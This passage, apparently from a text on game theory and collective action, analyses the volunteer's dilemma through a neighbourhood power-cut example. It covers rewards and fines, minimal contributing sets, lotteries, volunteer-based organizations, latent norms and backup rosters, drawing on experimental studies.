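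But a household that pays nothing into the fund still gets its power back, so the fund is itself a public good. Households will be tempted to free-ride on it unless someone can compel them to pay or an outsider, such as the electricity company, pays for them. Earlier experiments had found that groups of four benefit from being able to set up their own sanctions or binding commitments. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that groups of eight or twelve almost never managed to create such institutions.

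Individuals can also punish each other without a formal institution. In laboratory games where members could pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of what people had, while contributions in games without punishment fell to very low levels. A purely selfish person who will never meet the free-rider again would not pay to punish them. Punishment has also worked in groups of ten, though some evidence suggests that each member of such a group punishes less and leaves it to the others, which would make punishing a free-rider a volunteer's dilemma too.

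Whether a reward or a penalty is cheaper depends on how many contributors the group needs. In 1980, Pamela Oliver argued that rewards suit efforts that need a few people and penalties suit those that need nearly everyone. If all ten households must call, a fine for silence costs nothing to administer while everyone complies, whereas a reward would go to all ten. If one call is enough, fining every silent household more than 0.2 produces ten calls when nine are unnecessary. A fine that applies only when nobody calls would waste fewer calls. At 1 per household, it would cut the chance of no call from 17% to 8%.

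### Does payment drive volunteers away?

These calculations assume that a reward only reduces the cost of acting. But payment may also reduce the warm glow that leads some people to act. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that a market in blood would discourage donors who gave it freely.

A Swiss survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, published in 1997, shows how large the effect can be. Switzerland needed a community to accept a store for nuclear waste, and every other community would benefit if one did. In the village under consideration, 51% of the residents interviewed said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that the government would pay each resident more than $2,000 a year, only 25% said they would. The question was hypothetical, and the offer may have made some residents think the store was more dangerous than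 they had supposed.

Evidence on rewarding blood donors is mixed. In an experiment reported in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited Swedish students to take the health examination for new donors. Among the women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could give the money to charity. Payment had no significant effect on the men. In 2012, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that gifts such as T-shirts and coupons substantially increased donations at American Red Cross blood drives, although many of the extra donors came from nearby drives that offered no gifts.

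Losing some willing people matters less when a group needs only one volunteer. If 1% of a thousand people would do a job unpaid, and payment put off half of them without attracting anyone new, the chance of having no volunteers would still be less than 1%. The Swiss village was deciding by majority, so losing half of its supporters would have changed the result.

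## Deciding in advance who will act

Refunds, rewards and fines change what a contribution is worth to the person who makes it. A group can also decide beforehand who will contribute, without changing the payoffs. The households on the street already have enough reason to call if nobody else will, but they haven't agreed whose job it is.

### Naming as many people as the job needs

Suppose the four households on the side street, where two calls bring the crew, agree in advance which two will call. This selects one of the game's six efficient equilibria, so each household does best by following the plan if it expects the others to. The crew always comes and the average payoff is 0.90, whereas in the best symmetric equilibrium the crew comes 91% of the time and the average payoff is 0.77.

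van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, called a group like the two named households a *minimal contributing set*. Its essential property, they proposed, is "criticalness": each member's contribution is necessary, and each member knows it. Among themselves, the members of the set play the game in which everyone is needed, and nobody in that game can free-ride.

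van de Kragt and colleagues pointed out that contributing is still not a dominant strategy. A named household does better to stay quiet if it thinks the other will let it down, or if it thinks an unnamed neighbour will step in. They called contributing "reasonable" because each member can expect reasonable behaviour from others in the same position. As in any game where everyone is needed, this takes more trust in a larger set, and larger sets also fail more often by accident. If each member is 95% reliable, a set of two succeeds 90% of the time and a set of twenty only 36% of the time.

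As Rapoport (1985) explains in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, each member of a group in their experiments received real money and chose privately whether to contribute it. Everyone got the good if enough members contributed, and the number required was always smaller than the group. Groups that could talk beforehand worked out how many contributors they needed and decided who they would be. Every group that did this got the good, with almost no waste. Of the groups that could not talk, 35% failed, and slightly over half of the successful ones had more contributors than they needed, so fewer than a third of these groups had exactly the number required.

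One would expect about that from people who decide separately. If the company waits for three calls on the street of ten, and everyone there is equally likely to call, it will get exactly three calls on at most 27% of evenings, however likely each person is to call.

But discussion does more than let people name contributors, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from naming them. Ledyard's survey reports that discussion raised contributions from 31% to about 72% in a 1977 experiment without a threshold, where there was no set of contributors to name. The researchers came to think that talk works because people make promises or begin to feel like a group. Talk ought to help more in threshold games, because there is something to coordinate, but the results are mixed. Ledyard cites two other studies, by Chamberlin and by Palfrey and Rosenthal, where communication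 had no discernible effect.

In later experiments without a threshold, people seemed to treat a promise as binding only once everyone in the group had made one, and everyone did so in only about half of the fourteen-person groups. A minimal contributing set needs promises only from its own members, which should be easier to collect. It also helps if people can check on one another. In a 1990 experiment by Sell and Wilson, also without a threshold, groups of six contributed 34% when members could announce their intentions but not see what others had done, and 59% when they could do both.

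### Drawing lots

If two households are to be named, the group still has to choose which two, and each household would rather the others were chosen. A lottery settles this without an argument. The ten households could number themselves from 0 to 9 and agree that the last digit of the time when the lights go out decides who calls. If the power fails at 7:43, household 3 calls.

This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A random signal recommends an action to each player, and each does best by following the recommendation if the others follow theirs. Whichever household the clock picks, the result is an equilibrium with a single caller, so nobody has to enforce the rule.

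This rule differs from a mixed strategy because the households share a signal. Under the rule, each household calls on a tenth of evenings, and there is always exactly one call. If each household instead called on a tenth of evenings independently at random, nobody would call 35% of the time. The advantage is larger when the company waits for three calls and the clock picks three consecutive numbers. The repair then always happens and the average payoff is 0.94, whereas in the best symmetric equilibrium the repair happens 77% of the time and the average payoff is 0.70.

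All this assumes that anyone chosen by lot would rather act than see the effort fail. Battaglini and Palfrey's *Organizing for Collective Action* gives an example where that is false. A community needs three of its ten members to spend an afternoon organising an event. The event is worth 0.5 to each member, and each places a private value between 0 and 1 on keeping the afternoon free.

Before the draw, every member favors it. Even a member with a cost of 1 has only a 30% chance of being picked, so the draw has an expected cost of 0.3 for that member and a benefit of 0.5. Once picked, the same member refuses to contribute, because contributing would cost 1 and bring only 0.5. Anyone else who is picked and has a cost above 0.5 also refuses.

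These refusals then lead others to refuse. Suppose that all costs from 0 to 1 are equally likely and that only the three people picked might help. If everyone with a cost below 0.5 helped, each would have a 25% chance that both of the others would help. Helping would therefore be worth only 0.125, and anyone with a higher cost would refuse. The chance that both of the others would help would then fall below 2%, so nearly everyone left would refuse too, until nobody helped.

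A draw works if the good is worth more to each member than the highest possible cost, because the group then only has to settle who acts. It also works if the community can compel people to serve, as courts do with jurors. Dividing the work is sometimes enough to make a draw work. If three people can share each afternoon's work equally, the event needs nine helpers and none bears a cost above 0.33, so anyone picked would rather help than lose an event worth 0.5. Battaglini and Palfrey doubt that many jobs can be divided finely enough for even the least willing member to accept a share.

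### Asking who is willing

Where the community cannot compel people or divide the work, Battaglini and Palfrey propose a *volunteer-based organization*:

1. Each member says whether they are willing to help.
2. If fewer than k are willing, nobody acts.
3. If k or more are willing, a lottery picks exactly k of them.

The people the lottery picks form a minimal contributing set, and each has reason to act. Each knows that exactly k − 1 others are about to act, so the effort will fail if they don't, and they said yes only because their cost was below v.

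The temptation to free-ride moves to the first step, where a member can claim to be unwilling and hope that enough others say yes. A member with a cost of c should say yes if

chance that exactly k − 1 others are willing × v > chance of being picked × c

In the example of three helpers out of ten, the two sides are equal at a cost of about 0.26. A member with that cost has a 30% chance of being the one whose answer saves the event, which is worth 0.149 on average. Saying yes brings a 58% chance of having to give up the afternoon, which also comes to 0.149. Members with lower costs say yes and the rest say no. With the same values, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

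| How the community chooses its three helpers | Chance that the event takes place | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides separately | 0% | 0 |
| Lottery among all ten, with refusals allowed | 0% | 0 |
| Lottery among the willing | 50% | 0.23 |
| Compulsory lottery among all ten | 100% | 0.35 |

About 95% of such communities contain at least three people with costs below 0.5, so the procedure achieves roughly half of the successes possible without compulsion. It does better than separate decisions because nobody wastes an afternoon when there are too few helpers or already enough. People therefore risk less by saying yes than by simply turning up, so more of them say yes.

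A community might try to discourage false refusals by setting a stricter quorum, such as canceling an event that needs three helpers unless four are willing. Battaglini and Palfrey note that such a rule could help in principle. In this example, it raises the share of members who say yes from 26% to 34%, but the event takes place only 46% of the time. The community would also have to cancel an event that had enough helpers, and members who doubted it would do so would have no extra reason to say yes. Even the ordinary rule works only if people believe the community will cancel, because those who expect a second appeal whenever the first falls short can safely refuse the first.

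Volunteers appear to invent arrangements like this by themselves. Battaglini and Palfrey say that similar ones arose in several experiments where players could talk, including the 1983 experiment.

The procedure helps most in groups of moderate size. Take their earlier example, in which the good is worth 0.8, a group needs 0.2 × n^0.85 contributors, and contributions without organization stop at about 200 members. With organization, the condition above gives:

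| Group size (n) | Contributors needed | Share of the group | Success without organization | Success with a volunteer-based organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71 | 7% | 0% | 55% |
| 10,000 | about 500 | 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 100,000 | about 3,560 | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 25,200 | 3% | 0% | less than 0.001% |

The organization eventually fails even though it needs an ever smaller share of its members. With 25,200 places to fill, one person's answer has almost no chance of deciding whether the effort goes ahead, but someone who says yes still runs a substantial risk of being picked if it does. Only people with tiny costs say yes, and there are too few of them. Asking for volunteers therefore does not move the n^(2/3) boundary.

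Groups must also think organizing is worthwhile. Battaglini and Palfrey show that if setting up the procedure costs each member even a small fixed amount, sufficiently large groups will not bother, because the gain from organizing shrinks towards zero as groups grow. They therefore expect a divide between smaller groups, which organize and often succeed, and larger ones, which stay unorganized and hardly ever do. Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of eight and twelve almost never managed to set up institutions, which suggests that the divide may occur at a much smaller size than the model implies. However, those institutions could bind their members, and people may resist that more than a request for volunteers.

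### Singling someone out without a meeting

People often cannot hold a vote or a draw. As with unequal costs, they can still coordinate if something visible singles one of them out, such as a uniform or a seat next to the telephone. In *Take one for the team!*, Diekmann and Przepiorka study how such differences give rise to *latent norms*. Most research on norms is about how groups enforce them, but a group can punish people for departing from a behaviour only if that behaviour already exists. Diekmann and Przepiorka use the volunteer's dilemma to study how it could emerge when people cannot communicate.

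On the street, the process might begin with a household that has the company's number on its fridge. It calls during the first power cut because calling is easy for it, and during the second because everyone now expects it to. By the fifth, this has become a rule without anyone proposing it, and the neighbours feel entitled to the call and grumble if the household doesn't make it.

Complaining about a job left undone also takes a volunteer. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, model punishment as a volunteer's dilemma. According to their title, groups whose members differ can overcome the problem. A visible difference may therefore help by showing both who should do the job and who should speak up if it isn't done.

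In an emergency among strangers, the victim or a bystander can pick one person to act. First-aid courses teach people to point at someone and say, "You in the red jacket, call an ambulance." That person is then almost certain to be pivotal, provided the others heard the request and leave the call to them. Refusing a direct request is also embarrassing, so the request changes expectations and, slightly, the payoffs.

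The method's weakness is that everyone else stops thinking about the call. If the person in the red jacket has no phone or does not understand the language, the victim may be worse off than if nobody had been named. One safeguard is to ask the person to report back after calling.

### Who bears the burden

Under a latent norm, the work tends to go to whoever finds it easiest, which keeps the group's total loss low but puts it all on one member. Over ten power cuts, the household with the number on its fridge loses 2.0 and its neighbours lose nothing. Practice makes the arrangement harder to change, because the regular caller learns which menu option to press and the others never do. Neighbours who see that capable people get the work have a reason to seem less capable. If the regular caller moves away, the street loses its volunteer and the only household that knew how to report a fault.

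A lottery is fair in another sense, because everyone faces the same risk, but the choice doesn't depend on how much effort the job takes each person. In the example of the community event, a compulsory lottery uses an average of 1.5 in effort each time, whereas three helpers from a volunteer-based organization use about 0.39 in total. The compulsory lottery still yields the higher average payoff, because the event always takes place. Members for whom the job takes the most effort would be right to feel that they had borne the burden of guaranteeing the event for everyone else.

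Members who volunteer are better off than if they had said no, although asking for volunteers seems to exploit them because about a quarter of the members do all the work. When a member says yes, the chance of the event rises from 42% to 72%. A member with a cost of 0.1 ends up with 0.30 on average, compared with 0.21 for a member with a cost of 0.9, who never helps. Members who say no are still free-riding if they could have helped at a cost below 0.5, and the same people may say no every year. A community that wants to share the work more evenly could excuse those who served last time, but it might then find too few others willing.

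When a job recurs, a duty roster shares the work by having people take turns, which needs no enforcement when one contributor is enough. People know their dates in advance, so they can prepare or swap a turn that falls on a bad night. Swaps avoid some of the waste of a fixed order, which is set without regard to who is busy.

### When the chosen person fails

A roster relies on one household at a time. If the household on duty is away or asleep on 10% of evenings and the others leave the call to it, the street stays dark on those evenings. That is better than the 17% failure rate when all ten households decide separately, but if the household on duty were unavailable more than 17% of the time, the roster would be less reliable than having none.

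The obvious remedy is a backup, but a self-interested backup will call only if it can see that the first household has not called. Otherwise its call makes a difference on only 10% of evenings, so it would give up 0.2 for an average benefit of 0.1, even though the call would be worth 1.0 on average to the whole street. If it learns that nobody has called, it gains 0.8 by calling. The failure rate is then 1%, provided the two households are each absent 10% of the time, independently of each other. Hospitals and software companies run on-call rosters this way, passing an alert to a second person if the first does not acknowledge it within a set time.

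But if the backup steps in quickly, the household on duty may leave the call to the backup. It will call only if waiting for the backup is worse than calling. If a call is as much trouble as ten minutes of darkness, as in the waiting game, the backup should wait more than ten minutes. A longer delay gives the household on duty more reason to call, but it leaves everyone in the dark for longer when that household really is away. The delay can be shorter if households value the roster for future power cuts or would be ashamed to be caught shirking.

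The same tension arises when several people must act. Suppose the company needs three calls and each named household is 95% reliable. Naming three households brings the crew 86% of the time. Naming four brings it 99% of the time if all four keep to the plan, but each household's call then decides the outcome only about 14% of the time, because the other three are usually enough. That is too little to justify a cost of 0.2. The street would do better to name three callers and contact a fourth only if one of them has not called.
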